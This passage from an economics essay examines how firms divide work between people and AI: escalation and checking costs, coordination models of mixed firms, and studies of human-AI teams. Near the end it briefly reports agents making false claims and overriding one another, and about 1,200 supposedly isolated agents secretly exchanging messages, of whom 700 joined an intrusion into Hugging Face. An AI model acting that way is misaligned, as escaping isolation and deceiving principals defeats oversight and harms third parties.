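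Garicano also assumes that firms can keep creating tasks that are all worth 1. They seem more likely to start with the most valuable ones, in which case the reader's objection to Smith's essay applies here too. With an 80% success rate and a preparation cost of 0.3, a task worth less than 0.375 isn't worth preparing. If there is more compute than the tasks above that value can use, the price of compute still falls to zero.

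### What to delegate, when to escalate and who checks

A manager assigning a single task faces the same choices on a smaller scale. Suppose the finished task is worth $100 to the firm, the AI succeeds 80% of the time, and writing the instructions and gathering the data costs $20. Delegating pays if compute and checking together cost less than $60, provided that no one could do the job more cheaply and a failure does no further damage.

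When the AI gets stuck, the firm can pass the task to an expert. If the expert costs $120 an hour and needs 15 minutes, asking costs $30. When a solution is worth $100, asking is worthwhile if the expert's chance of success is above 30%. This threshold applies to tasks the AI has already failed, where the expert's success rate could be much lower than usual.

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) examines this choice for AI agents that can pass tasks to a stronger model. In its coding test, the stronger model was also less reliable on the harder tasks, so passing them on could fix only some of the failures. The test used only one pair of models, but the same could easily happen with a human expert.

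The knowledge-hierarchy model also assumes that workers know when they have failed, but AI systems often don't. Suppose an AI does 100 tasks, gets 80 right and flags 15 of its 20 failures. To find the other five, someone has to check all 85 unflagged answers. At $6 a check, this costs $510, or $102 for each error found, so it is worthwhile only if an undetected error costs more than $102.

An AI that flagged only five of its 20 failures would seem easier to manage because it asked for less help, but it would leave 15 errors among its 95 unflagged answers, and finding each one would cost $38. Checking is therefore more worthwhile when the AI is overconfident. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* likewise reports that as confidently wrong answers became more common, accuracy fell and the agents escalated fewer tasks, even though they needed more help. So a low escalation rate is poor evidence that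 an AI system is doing well, unless someone also checks a sample of the work it didn't escalate.

The firm must also choose who checks the work. In *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025), AI replaces the expert who answers workers' questions, and a human validates all the work that AI guides. The firm then profits most by hiring less knowledgeable frontline workers, because they can get answers from the AI. If those workers also do the validating, the firm saves money but its validators are less able to spot mistakes.

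*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) proposes splitting the human role between directors, who decide what they want and set the constraints for AI agents, and domain experts, who check the agents' work for hidden faults and accept liability for the result. The people checking the work are therefore qualified to do it and lose money if they miss something. But their verdicts are also good training data for AI, so the experts gradually help to automate their own jobs.

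### More than one kind of knowledge

The analysis so far ranks people and AI on one scale, so whoever handles the exceptions can solve every problem the worker can, and more. The AI systems of late 2026 don't fit on that scale. A system that can finish a day's programming but fails at booking a venue will sometimes need help from someone with far less knowledge of most subjects.

In *The Turing Valley* (2024), Ide and Talamàs drop the single scale. Problems now require two kinds of knowledge, with AI stronger in one and people stronger in the other. Nobody can tell beforehand who will be able to solve a given problem. In the paper's numerical example, 1,000 problems divide as follows:

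| Who can solve them | Problems |
|---|---|
| Both the person and the AI | 100 |
| Only the AI | 300 |
| Only the person | 200 |
| Neither | 400 |

The AI can solve more of the 1,000 problems than the person can, 400 to 300. If the AI goes first, it passes on 600 problems, of which the person can solve 200. That is a success rate of 33%, compared with 30% on fresh problems. The rate rises because the AI has removed 300 problems that the person would have spent time on without solving, along with 100 that the person could have solved. Unlike in the one-scale model, this gain doesn't require exceptions to take less time than fresh problems.

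Having the AI attempt each problem first is better than having both attempt every problem, because the person then spends no time on problems the AI can solve alone. As long as compute is plentiful relative to human time, the person's wage equals their success rate on the problems the AI passes on. If human time were more plentiful than compute, the gain would go to the owners of compute.

Suppose the AI improves at its weaker kind of knowledge and learns to solve 95 of the problems that only the person could solve, along with 210 that neither could. The person is then needed for 105 problems instead of 200. But the AI passes on only 295, so the person's success rate and wage both rise to 36%. If the AI had instead learned 105 of the person's problems and 190 of the others, the wage would have fallen to 31%. The effect on the wage depends on what share of the problems the AI learns to solve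 are ones the person could already solve.

This hopeful result depends on the two sides being bad at combining what they know. If they could pool their knowledge perfectly, they would already be solving many problems that neither can solve alone. Every problem the AI then learned to handle by itself would be one where the person had been useful. Ide and Talamàs prove that, in this case, progress in the AI's weaker area would always lower the wage. Better teamwork raises pay at any given level of AI ability, but it also gives people more to lose when AI catches up in the areas where they are strong.

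The example also shows why a common way of measuring people's contribution can mislead. Researchers often compare how well people and AI perform together with how well AI performs alone. Before the improvement, the person raised the success rate from 40% to 60%. Afterwards, the person raised it from 70.5% to 81%, an increase about half as large, although the person's time had become more valuable. The wage is the increase divided by the AI's failure rate, which fell from 60% to 29.5%.

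## Mixed teams and the limits of coordination

In that example, the person and the AI take turns, and either can solve a problem alone. But many products need several skills at once. Software needs both working code and clear documentation, so coders and writers have to produce it together. In the model by Imas and colleagues, people and copies of an AI system form firms to do this kind of work. Coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and writers score the reverse. A firm's size and each worker's earnings depend on how well its members work together as well as on their skill at their tasks.

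### Competence and coordination ability

A firm's competence sets its output per worker at a given size. It is the harmonic mean of the members' average scores on each task, just as one person's competence is the harmonic mean of their own scores. Six coders therefore have a competence of only 1.8, the same as one coder. Three coders and three writers average 5 at both tasks, so their competence is 5.

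Coordination ability governs how output per worker changes as a firm grows. For a firm of *m* workers:

output per worker = competence × e^(1.75 × *m* / (1 + *m*)) × (1 + *m*)^(coordination − 1)

"Coordination" here is the average of the members' coordination scores. The middle term is the gain from dividing the work more finely, which grows quickly at first and then levels off. The last term is the net effect of having more colleagues. Each worker can build on more people's output but has less attention for each of them. If coordination is below 1, this term shrinks as the firm grows.

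Output per worker therefore rises, peaks and falls. At the peak, the proportional gain from dividing work a little further, 1.75/(1 + *m*)², equals the proportional loss from stretched attention, (1 − coordination)/(1 + *m*). Solving for *m* gives:

best size = 1.75 / (1 − coordination) − 1

Coders and writers have a coordination score of 0.75, so their best firm size is six. Twelve coders produce 59.5 units in two firms of six but only 57.2 in one firm of twelve. With a score of 0.95 the best size would be 34, and with 0.99 it would be 174. At 1 or above there is no best size, because a larger firm always produces more per worker. If everyone became twice as good at their tasks, every firm would produce twice as much, but the best size would not change, because competence does not appear in the formula for it.

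### What people earn without AI

The example has six coders, six writers and two coordinators, who score 1 at both tasks but 0.97 at coordination. Prices and wages are measured in units of the cost of running one AI copy. Output sells for 0.3 a unit, and nobody will work for less than a reservation wage of 0.25. Firms compete for workers until they break even, so workers receive everything the firms earn.

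A coder working alone produces 3.6 units. In a firm of six coders, each produces 5.0 and earns 1.49. If the coders and writers form two mixed firms of six instead, output per person rises to 13.8 and pay rises to 4.13, nearly three times what the coders earned before, even though their coding skill hasn't changed.

Adding a coordinator to a mixed team of six raises its output by 8.3 units, from 82.7 to 91.0, even though it lowers the team's competence from 5 to 4.4. According to the formula, a seventh member who was just as bad at both tasks as the coordinator but had the usual coordination score of 0.75 would have added only 2.6 units. The rest of the gain comes from making the other six more productive. Coordinators look like the weakest workers and would earn only 0.70 working alone, but on the team they earn 2.41, well above what a coder earns in an all-coder firm. Specialists' pay also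 rises slightly, to 4.15.

### How a team of people can beat a better AI

Suppose firms can also run copies of an AI system with the average person's scores, 1.69 at each task and 0.78 at coordination. The copies work best in firms of about seven and produce 4.9 units each, just over a third of what each member of a mixed human team produces. Even an AI that scored 4 at both tasks, more than twice the competence of any person, would produce only 11.7 units per copy. It would need to score about 4.7 at both tasks to match the human team.

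Imas and colleagues call this advantage of complementary teams "mosaic intelligence". Benchmarks that compare an AI system with one person at a time would not show it. The advantage also depends on the model's assumption that there is only one type of AI, so that every copy has the same profile. If a developer offered one AI with a coder's scores and another with a writer's, both as good at coordination as the average person, firms could pair them as they pair people. The copies would then produce 14.7 units each, and the human team would no longer outproduce them.

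### Pay and jobs in the four regimes

The example has two markets. One is so large that the output of fourteen people hardly affects the price. The other is a niche whose buyers want at most 200 units at any price. Pay and employment depend on whether AI improves at tasks, at coordination or at both:

| | AI's score at each task | AI's coordination score | Specialists' pay | Coordinators' pay | People with jobs |
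|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | – | 4.15 | 2.41 | All 14 |
| Minimal AGI | 1.69 | 0.78 | 2.90 | 1.30 | All 14 |
| Supercompetent AI | 12 | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.48 | All 14 |
| Supercooperative AI | 1.69 | 1.60 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 12 specialists, about 1 coordinator |
| ASI | 12 | 1.05 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 12 specialists |

With minimal AGI, everyone keeps a job, but specialists' pay falls by 30% and coordinators' by 46%. AI firms can produce a unit for 0.20, and competition lowers the price from 0.30 to that cost. More than half of the specialists now work in firms made up mostly of AI copies. A specialist's two task scores average 5, about three times the AI's 1.69. After a small deduction for weaker coordination, hiring a specialist saves the firm 2.90 AI copies, and the specialist's pay equals that saving.

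These figures measure pay against the cost of compute. The product has become a third cheaper, so a specialist's pay buys slightly more of it than before, 14.4 units instead of 13.8, while a coordinator's pay buys 6.4 units instead of 8.0. How much worse off people are therefore depends on how much of their spending goes to things AI has made cheaper. It also depends on the number of AI types. If firms could rent the two specialised models described above, specialists' pay would be only about 0.94 by the same formulas.

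Supercompetence makes each AI copy far more productive, but AI firms still have only about seven copies. The specialists withdraw to the niche market, where a full-size AI firm would produce more than buyers want. The coordinators join AI firms and now earn more than the specialists. A coordinator does a twelfth as much task work as an AI copy, which is worth 0.08, but also improves the firm's coordination, which is worth another 0.39.

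Supercooperative AI is no better at tasks than the average person, but its output per copy keeps rising as the firm grows, so a single giant AI firm takes over the large market. It can't grow to full size in the niche market, where all the specialists still have work. About half of the coordinators' labour goes unused, because AI now coordinates better than they do.

With ASI, the specialists are worse than AI at everything but still produce 165 of the niche market's 187 units because of comparative advantage. Their wage of 0.27 is only 8% above their reservation wage, so a slightly better alternative to working would make them leave. Imas and colleagues stress that the result describes AI around the threshold of ASI, and they do not consider employment if AI improves further. The supercooperative example uses a much higher coordination score than the ASI example, so the difference in specialists'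 pay between the two isn't due to task skill alone.

Pay need not fall steadily as AI improves. When better AI makes larger firms worthwhile, good coordination becomes more valuable. In another of the paper's examples, human coordinators' pay therefore rises for a while before it falls. If the firms had kept the same size and mix of workers, pay would have fallen throughout.

### Gradual and sudden displacement

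To study how people lose their jobs, Imas and colleagues raise the reservation wage from 0.25 to 1, the same as the cost of an AI copy. At that wage no firm hires the coordinators, so only the specialists have jobs to lose.

AI copies displace people gradually when both work in the same firm. Suppose the AI's coordination score is 0.96 and its task scores rise together from 3. At first, a niche firm of eleven members includes 4.6 human specialists (the model allows fractions of a worker). At a task score of 3.15 it includes 2.4, and near 3.30 it includes none. At that point, a balanced group of specialists is still about 50% better at the tasks, but in a firm of this size their lower coordination score (0.75, against the AI's 0.96) cancels out the whole advantage.

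Displacement is sudden when people and AI copies work in separate firms. Suppose the AI scores 4 at both tasks and its coordination score rises from 0.80. All twelve specialists keep their jobs until the score reaches about 0.852. At that point, AI-only firms can produce more cheaply than human-only firms paying the reservation wage, so the human-only firms close and all twelve specialists lose their jobs.

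Whether employment declines slowly or suddenly depends on whether mixing people and AI is productive. If a mixed firm does better than a combination of human-only and AI-only firms, employers replace people a few at a time as the best mix changes. If it does worse, people have jobs only as long as human-only firms produce more per dollar of wages than AI-only firms produce per dollar of compute. Better AI coordination can change whether mixing is productive, so a slow decline in employment could end in a sudden one.

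The threshold of 0.852 also depends heavily on the higher reservation wage. If specialists would still work for 0.25, a human team could produce a unit for 0.018. An AI copy with task scores of 4 could produce at most 23 units at any coordination score up to 1, so each unit would cost at least 0.043. In this example, the jobs disappear at 0.852 both because AI has improved and because people have a good alternative to working.

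For a simpler economy with one type of person, Imas and colleagues derive a general condition that adds coordination to comparative advantage. People stop working when:

best relative task productivity + (human coordination − AI coordination) × ln(1 + best size of an AI firm) ≤ reservation wage / cost of an AI copy

"Best relative task productivity" is a person's productivity relative to an AI copy's at the task that suits the person best. In the paper's example, AI is twice as productive as people at every task, so this term is 0.5, and the right-hand side is 0.6. People score 0.95 at coordination. When AI scores 0.80, the left-hand side is 0.64 and people have jobs. People lose their jobs when AI's score reaches about 0.88, even though they still coordinate better than AI.

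In a note announcing the paper, Imas expects AI to affect wages before market structure or employment. Wages do change first with minimal AGI, and also in the case of sudden job loss, where pay falls from 1.14 to 1 before the jobs disappear. But in the gradual example, pay is already at the reservation wage, the least workers would accept, and stays there as jobs disappear. Steady wages would therefore be a poor sign of safety for workers who already earn close to that minimum.

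### What the results depend on

Imas and colleagues describe these as scenarios rather than forecasts, and call the formula for output per worker a little "ad hoc". Some of the conclusions hold under more general assumptions, including the shift to very large firms once AI coordination passes the threshold, but the particular wages and thresholds do not. They checked whether a rival firm could profitably enter by testing 47 points along the path in the example of sudden displacement, but only four in the example of gradual displacement.

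Firms in the model can rent any number of AI copies at a fixed price, so compute never becomes scarce in the way Smith's argument requires. Markets are also perfectly competitive, so every firm breaks even, and an outsider can reorganise the whole economy if nobody loses by it. If a monopolist instead kept the price of AI copies high, people would earn more by taking the copies' place. Workers can move between firms without retraining or looking for a job.

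Averaging everyone's coordination score also leaves out how a firm is organised. A real firm might put its best coordinator in charge of the others, or have workers pass difficult problems to an expert. In the model, a coordinator has the same effect whatever their role in the firm.

Imas and colleagues cite early evidence that startups built around AI employ 25% fewer people than comparable startups, and consider it consistent with their model. But firm size in the model includes AI copies, which a headcount leaves out. A startup with 25% fewer employees and a thousand agents would be very large by the model's definition.

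### How well AI agents work together

In *How and when does AGI transform the economy?* (2026), the essay accompanying the paper, Imas, Koh and Legg treat coordination thresholds, as well as AI skills, as triggers for economic transformation. How close AI is to a coordination score of 1 therefore matters a great deal.

The best available estimate comes from Toby Ord's analysis of swarms, groups of AI agents that work in parallel. As Clark explains in *Import AI 475* (2026), using ten times as many agents achieves only three to five times as much, measured against giving a single agent ten times as many tokens (the pieces of text a model processes). Imas and colleagues express this as a coordination score of 0.48 to 0.68, below the 0.75 they assume for human specialists. Their formula would then put the best size of an AI-only firm at two to five copies.

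This may understate what swarms are worth, because they save time. The model includes only output and cost, as Imas and colleagues acknowledge. In Ord's analysis, a swarm of four agents needed about twice as many tokens as one agent to achieve the same result. But each agent processed only half as many tokens as the single agent, so the swarm could in theory finish in half the time. A firm that needs results quickly might be willing to pay double for them.

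Larger teams also show diminishing returns. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a paper on training groups of agents with collective rewards, cites Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5 on 24-hour tasks. Scores kept rising as teams grew from one agent to a hundred, but by less and less. In the paper's own agent organisations, the amount of code grew more slowly than the number of agents, while public communication grew faster. This is close to the model's assumption about attention. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), efficiency per agent first rose with team size and then fell, as in the model.

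The most impressive result from a large team is OpenAI's resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to *Avalon-M1*, the group that produced the proof had around ten thousand agents working at once. But OpenAI's researchers did some of the coordinating. They chose which version of the problem each group worked on, moved agents between problems and passed insights between groups. Nobody tried the problem with a single agent, so it is hard to tell how much the size of the group contributed.

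Imas and colleagues report that Noam Brown of OpenAI attributes less than 10% of recent breakthroughs to coordination among agents. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) also doubts that swarms will make AI dramatically more capable. A better test, which Imas and colleagues recommend, would be to increase the number of identical copies while holding the compute for each copy fixed.

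The results depend on the task and on how the agents divide it. Imas and colleagues cite tests from 2025 in which adding agents lowered performance by 39–70% on planning tasks where each step depended on the one before. In *Local Work, Global Progress* (2026), by contrast, a team of three agents planned routes for robots that could collide with one another. The team found collision-free routes in every run, and its routes were better than those of a single agent controlling all the robots. Each agent planned its own robots' routes and was told how its changes affected the others. Adding agents still had diminishing returns, since on a larger task six agents typically searched about twice as fast as one.

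AI copies could eventually coordinate better than people because they represent information in the same way, can hand over their complete working state, and need not have careers of their own. But being identical does not always help. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) describes one-shot games in which copies of a model had to coordinate without communicating. The benchmark was the Nash equilibrium, a standard game-theory solution in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. Pairs of copies beat it in most types of game, especially when they had to choose the same action. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, did worse than the benchmark when the two copies had to choose different actions. Larger teams were much less reliable. Division of labour requires workers to do different things, so copies that think alike may need someone, or some rule, to assign the work.

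Copies may also make the same mistakes. If ten agents each have a 20% chance of solving a problem and their errors are independent, there is an 89% chance that at least one will succeed. If they all fail on the same problems, the chance is still 20%. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) examines this independence with 13 open-weight models in teams of up to 30 agents, and distinguishes tasks where one good answer is enough from tasks where it is not.

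AI agents also will not always share a goal. When people trade through them, each agent may act for a different person. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams of such agents with a single agent that served everyone. The teams did worse in every environment, even when the agents could talk to one another. In the personal-assistant tests, the single agent fulfilled a targeted request about twice as often. Agents in teams stalled, overrode one another's actions and made false claims. A higher coordination score for copies that share an employer would therefore be little evidence of how well agents deal with one another across a market.

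Agents can also coordinate well for the wrong purpose. During cybersecurity tests in July 2026, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, and 700 of them took part in an intrusion into the AI company Hugging Face. Imas and colleagues treat the incident as a breakdown of coordination because the agents did not carry out their assigned tasks, yet hundreds of agents did organise themselves. A firm needs agents that can work together and also do the job it gave them, and the model combines the two in a single coordination score.

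Human coordinators have the most to lose if AI improves in both respects. Mollick had expected people to manage AI agents by dividing the work among them, but in *The Dot and the Swarm* (2026) he now thinks that forecast was mistaken because agents have learned to organise work themselves. This is consistent with the evidence of diminishing returns, since a team can do without a human manager and still gain little from its hundredth member. In the model, coordinators earn more than specialists only because they are better than AI at coordination. If agents close that gap, experience of managing people will not be enough to keep coordinators' pay high.

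## What studies of joint human and AI work have found

In the models above, firms know what each worker is good at and divide the work accordingly. In most experiments on joint work, a person and an AI system instead attempt the same task and the person makes the final decision, so the result depends on how well that person can tell when the AI is right.

### Two tests of a team

Researchers judge teams of humans and AI by two tests that readers often confuse. A team passes the easier test if it does better than the person alone, and the harder one only if it also does better than the AI alone.

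Suppose a person answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly and an AI system answers 90% correctly, and their errors are independent. Out of 100 questions:

| Who is right | Questions |
|---|---|
| Both | 72 |
| Only the AI | 18 |
| Only the person | 8 |
| Neither | 2 |

Always following the AI gives 90 correct answers out of 100. Choosing at random between the human's answer and the AI's gives 85 on average. A team that always knew which answer to trust would get 98, missing only the two questions that both the human and the AI get wrong.

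The partners disagree on 26 questions. To beat the AI, the person has to settle more than 18 of them correctly, a success rate above 69%. To beat their own score of 80, the person needs to get only nine right, fewer than the 13 they would average by tossing a coin. A team can therefore outscore the person working alone even if the person is worse than a coin at deciding whom to trust.

The easier test is enough when the law or safety requires a person to do the job. An employer who could leave the whole job to AI needs the harder test. Even the harder test leaves out the cost of the person's time and assumes the employer knows beforehand which partner is better.

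### Chess teams and call centres

The best-known early success of joint human and computer work was in chess. In a 2005 "freestyle" tournament, which allowed players any help they liked, two American amateurs with three ordinary computers finished ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. The former world champion Garry Kasparov attributed the result to the amateurs' skill at directing their machines.

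Chess programs have since become far stronger than any person, so a human partner can add little. If the AI's accuracy in the example above rises from 90% to 98%, there are fewer than two questions in 100 that the person gets right and the AI gets wrong. To improve on the AI, the person would have to choose the right answer in over 92% of their disagreements.

The best-known workplace study, *Generative AI at Work* (2025) by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, followed more than 5,000 customer-support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. Agents with the assistant resolved about 15% more issues per hour. The less experienced and less skilled agents gained the most, as Garicano notes, while the best agents became only slightly faster and their quality slipped a little. Ide and Talamàs's model implies this pattern for AI that only advises, since advice is worth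 most to people who would otherwise fail. But the study did not compare the agents with AI answering customers by itself, so it covers only the easier test of whether people do better with AI than without it.

### Who is better alone

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) compared human-AI teams with people working alone and with whichever of the human or the AI did better alone. They drew on 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, most of which used older kinds of AI that classify or predict. They measured the differences in Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the usual spread of results. Teams beat people alone by 0.64, which would put a typical team at about the 74th percentile of people working alone, but fell short of the better partner by 0.23.

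The result depended heavily on which partner was better alone. When the person was better, the team beat both partners, by 0.46 on average. When the AI was better, the team did worse than the AI by 0.54. In more than 95% of these arrangements the person made the final decision, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to rely on the AI.

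Two tasks from one of the experiments illustrate this. The interface, the pool of participants and the AI's accuracy were the same for both:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

When only the person or only the AI was right about a hotel review, people sided with the correct one about 60% of the time, but they needed to do so 69% of the time to match the AI's accuracy. On birds, they sided with the correct one about 86% of the time and needed only 61% to match their own accuracy working alone. These are rough estimates that assume the person's and the AI's errors were independent.

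If an employer had an equal number of each task, assigning the hotel reviews to the AI alone and the bird task to the human-AI team would produce 81.5% correct answers, compared with 79.5% if the team did everything and 73% if the AI did.

Results also varied with the kind of task. On decisions, where people choose from a fixed set of options, teams fell short of the better partner by 0.27. On open-ended creative tasks, teams beat the better partner by 0.19, although this estimate comes from only 34 comparisons and the true effect could be zero. A person writing a document can leave routine passages to the AI, so some division of labour happens without planning, whereas both partners usually do the whole task when making a decision. Only three of the experiments assigned people and AI separate parts in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 is too uncertain to rely on.

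### Experiments with generative AI

Generative AI, which can write and converse, has since largely replaced the systems tested in those experiments. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents search 15,495 records for experiments with generative AI and extract the results. The agents found 420 suitable papers. As before, teams did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better partner alone, by 0.35.

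The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, because most researchers never measured how AI did alone. Leaving out eight unusual experiments reduces the shortfall to 0.20. Its confidence interval also overlaps with the one from 2024, so the larger shortfall is poor evidence that teams are getting worse. The gain over people alone may be overstated, since smaller experiments reported larger effects.

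Teams did better on both tests when the partners divided the work, for instance by handling different parts of the task. This is the finding closest to gains from trade, but it comes from comparing experiments that also differed in other ways, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis to test. In this analysis, explanations from the AI were associated with larger gains over people alone, though they had made no significant difference in the earlier one.

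Two randomised trials show more directly what happens when AI joins a team. In *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025), Ju and Aral had more than 2,000 people make advertisements with either a human partner or an AI agent. Those with an AI partner produced far more per person and wrote better text, but the all-human pairs had better images. An employer could therefore have AI help with the text and people choose the images.

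The other trial, *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2026), by Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, involved nearly 800 professionals at Procter & Gamble. They developed product ideas alone or in pairs of one commercial and one technical specialist, and some had AI. Compared with individuals without AI, pairs without AI did about 0.24 standard deviations better, individuals with AI about 0.37 better, and pairs with AI about 0.39 better. A human colleague therefore added about 0.24 without AI but only about 0.02 with it. In the coder-and-writer model, specialists earn more because they supply each other's missing skill, but here the AI seems to have supplied it instead. The trial did not test AI alone, so it can't show whether people improved on what the AI would have produced without them.

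### Relying on AI too much or too little

People can lose the gains from working with AI by following bad advice or ignoring good advice. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026), by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, describes an experiment with 758 consultants, some of whom used GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 worked faster and better on tasks that suited the model. But on a task the researchers chose because the model would get it wrong, they were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without it.

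Doctors made the opposite mistake in a trial that Goh, Gallo and colleagues report in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024). Fifty doctors worked through difficult cases, half of them with GPT-4 and half with only their usual references. The doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors who had access to it gained little of its advantage.

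If a group pools its answers, nobody has to decide whom to trust. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses on over 2,100 written cases. Groups that mixed people and AI were more accurate than either doctors or AI systems alone, because the two made different kinds of errors.

Even a less accurate partner can help in this way if it makes different mistakes. Suppose two AI systems are each right 90% of the time and a person is right 80% of the time. If all three make independent errors, a majority vote on yes-or-no questions is right 95% of the time. If the two AI systems always make the same mistakes, they always outvote the person and the result stays at 90%. Pooling requires everyone to do the whole task, so it is worthwhile only where errors are serious enough to justify several diagnoses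 of the same patient.

### The cost of checking

Experiments on quality often don't measure time, but trials with software developers do. In one early trial, developers with the coding assistant Copilot finished a self-contained programming task in 56% less time. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 16 developers did 246 tasks on mature projects where they had an average of five years' experience. A random draw decided whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, yet the developers still believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster.

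METR (2026) ran a follow-up from August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI now reduced task time by an estimated 18% for the ten developers who had taken part in the first trial, and by an estimated 4% for the new recruits. Both confidence intervals include zero.

The true speedup was probably larger. Many developers refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who did join held back some tasks for the same reason. The trial therefore missed tasks on which AI would probably have helped most. Some participants also ran several agents at once and had trouble saying how long each task took. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have discouraged people from joining for reasons unrelated to AI.

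Developers did have some idea of which tasks AI would speed up. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimated a 6% speedup overall but a 12% speedup on tasks that developers had predicted would take much less time with AI. People who misjudge their average gain from AI may still be able to rank tasks by how much it helps, which is what they need to divide the work.

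Time on the clock can mislead, however, if a worker saves it by checking too little. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) models a worker who searches AI output for defects. The better the AI, the less time the worker should spend checking, but the time falls only with the logarithm of the AI's error rate. Suppose the worker trusts the AI too much by a factor of *m*, for example by thinking that errors are half as common as they are (*m* = 2). The net loss is then:

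minutes lost = time to find a defect × (*m* − 1 − ln *m*)

If finding a defect takes ten minutes on average, the worker saves about seven minutes of checking but causes ten minutes of damage later, a net loss of three minutes. At *m* = 4, the worker saves 14 minutes and causes 30 minutes of damage. The worker who trusts AI most therefore looks fastest, especially if someone else has to fix the errors. The paper's one experiment used AI reviewers, so how far people behave this way is untested.

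Checking can also fail because there is too much to check. *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026) describes three research teams whose AI assistants produced material faster than the teams could evaluate it. The teams logged 33 exchanges with AI, accepted the output of one and recorded no decision on 27. Two teams reduced their use of AI or switched it off at important moments. This evidence is largely anecdotal because it comes from only three teams.

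### Evidence from workplaces

AI generates three-quarters of Google's new code, up from a quarter in October 2024, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Human developers review that code, and one complex migration went six times faster than a year earlier. Yet Google DeepMind's October 2026 safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon*, concludes that AI research as a whole has not sped up significantly. It also says that some parts of that research are becoming automated, but that people remain involved.

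These findings are compatible, because faster coding shortens only part of a project. Suppose writing code takes half of a project's time and AI makes it six times faster. The whole project then goes only 1.7 times faster, and the work other than coding now takes up most of the time.

Google DeepMind's assessment may be changing. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief, said in late November that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent progress. This is one executive's judgement in an interview, whereas the October report is a formal assessment, but AI is advancing fast enough that much can change in a month.

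METR's outside review of Anthropic suggests a larger effect. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate. The estimate also covers the speed of a whole company's progress, which depends on people, agents and extra compute, so it is weak evidence of how well any one person works with AI.

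### Radiologists

People cite radiology more often than any other occupation as proof that AI complements experts. In 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists. A year later, an AI model called CheXNet beat radiologists on some benchmarks. But Garicano reports that by 2025, demand for radiologists and their pay were at record levels.

*The Algorithm Will See You Now* (Mousa, 2025), which Garicano draws on, reports that American training programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology posts in 2025, and that radiologists' average income was $520,000, about 48% more than in 2015. Consumer prices rose by over a third in the same period, so the real increase was closer to a tenth.

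In a study that Mousa cites, radiologists spent 36% of their time reading images. They also plan examinations, talk to patients and other doctors, and take responsibility for the result. If AI did all the reading and radiologists needed no time to check it, each could handle about 56% more patients. Employment would then fall unless demand grew as much, or the law or hospitals still required a radiologist on every scan.

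Radiologists' high pay is consistent with Garicano's regime in which every case requires a human act. It could also have a simpler explanation, that an ageing population needs more scans while the number of trained radiologists grows slowly. The case shows that a model can beat experts on a benchmark and still not replace them for at least eight years, but it is not evidence that radiologists with AI are more accurate than AI alone, which a hospital would want to know if the law let it choose.

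### How the findings compare with theory

Joint work seems to help where relative strengths differ. The pairs with AI wrote better text than the all-human pairs but made worse images, developers gained more on the tasks they expected to suit AI, and teams that divided the work did better than teams that didn't. None of these results directly tests comparative advantage, because the experiments measured speed or quality and rarely recorded what else the person's time or the compute could have been used for.

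This makes the harder test stricter than the theory requires. Suppose an AI system checks invoices with 97% accuracy, a freelancer with 95%, and the two together with 96%. The team fails the test, but the firm may still do best to give the freelancer all the invoices and use the compute for something more valuable. When a team does worse than the AI alone, the firm has a reason to stop having both do the same task, but the person may still be worth hiring for a different one.

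Udinmwen reports that some researchers at OpenAI run up bills of as much as $23,000 a day for coding agents. A person who saved 5% of that by judging which experiments to run would be worth $1,150 a day, even if the agents wrote better code than that person.

As AI improves, the results of the two tests should differ more. A person gains more from a better assistant, as the returning developers probably did within a year, but finds it harder to add anything to the AI, as happened in chess. The 2024 analysis fits this, since teams gained most over people alone, and lost most against AI alone, when the AI was the stronger partner. A smaller human contribution to each task does not by itself mean lower pay. In the example with 1,000 problems, the person's wage rose even though the increase in the team's success rate fell by half.

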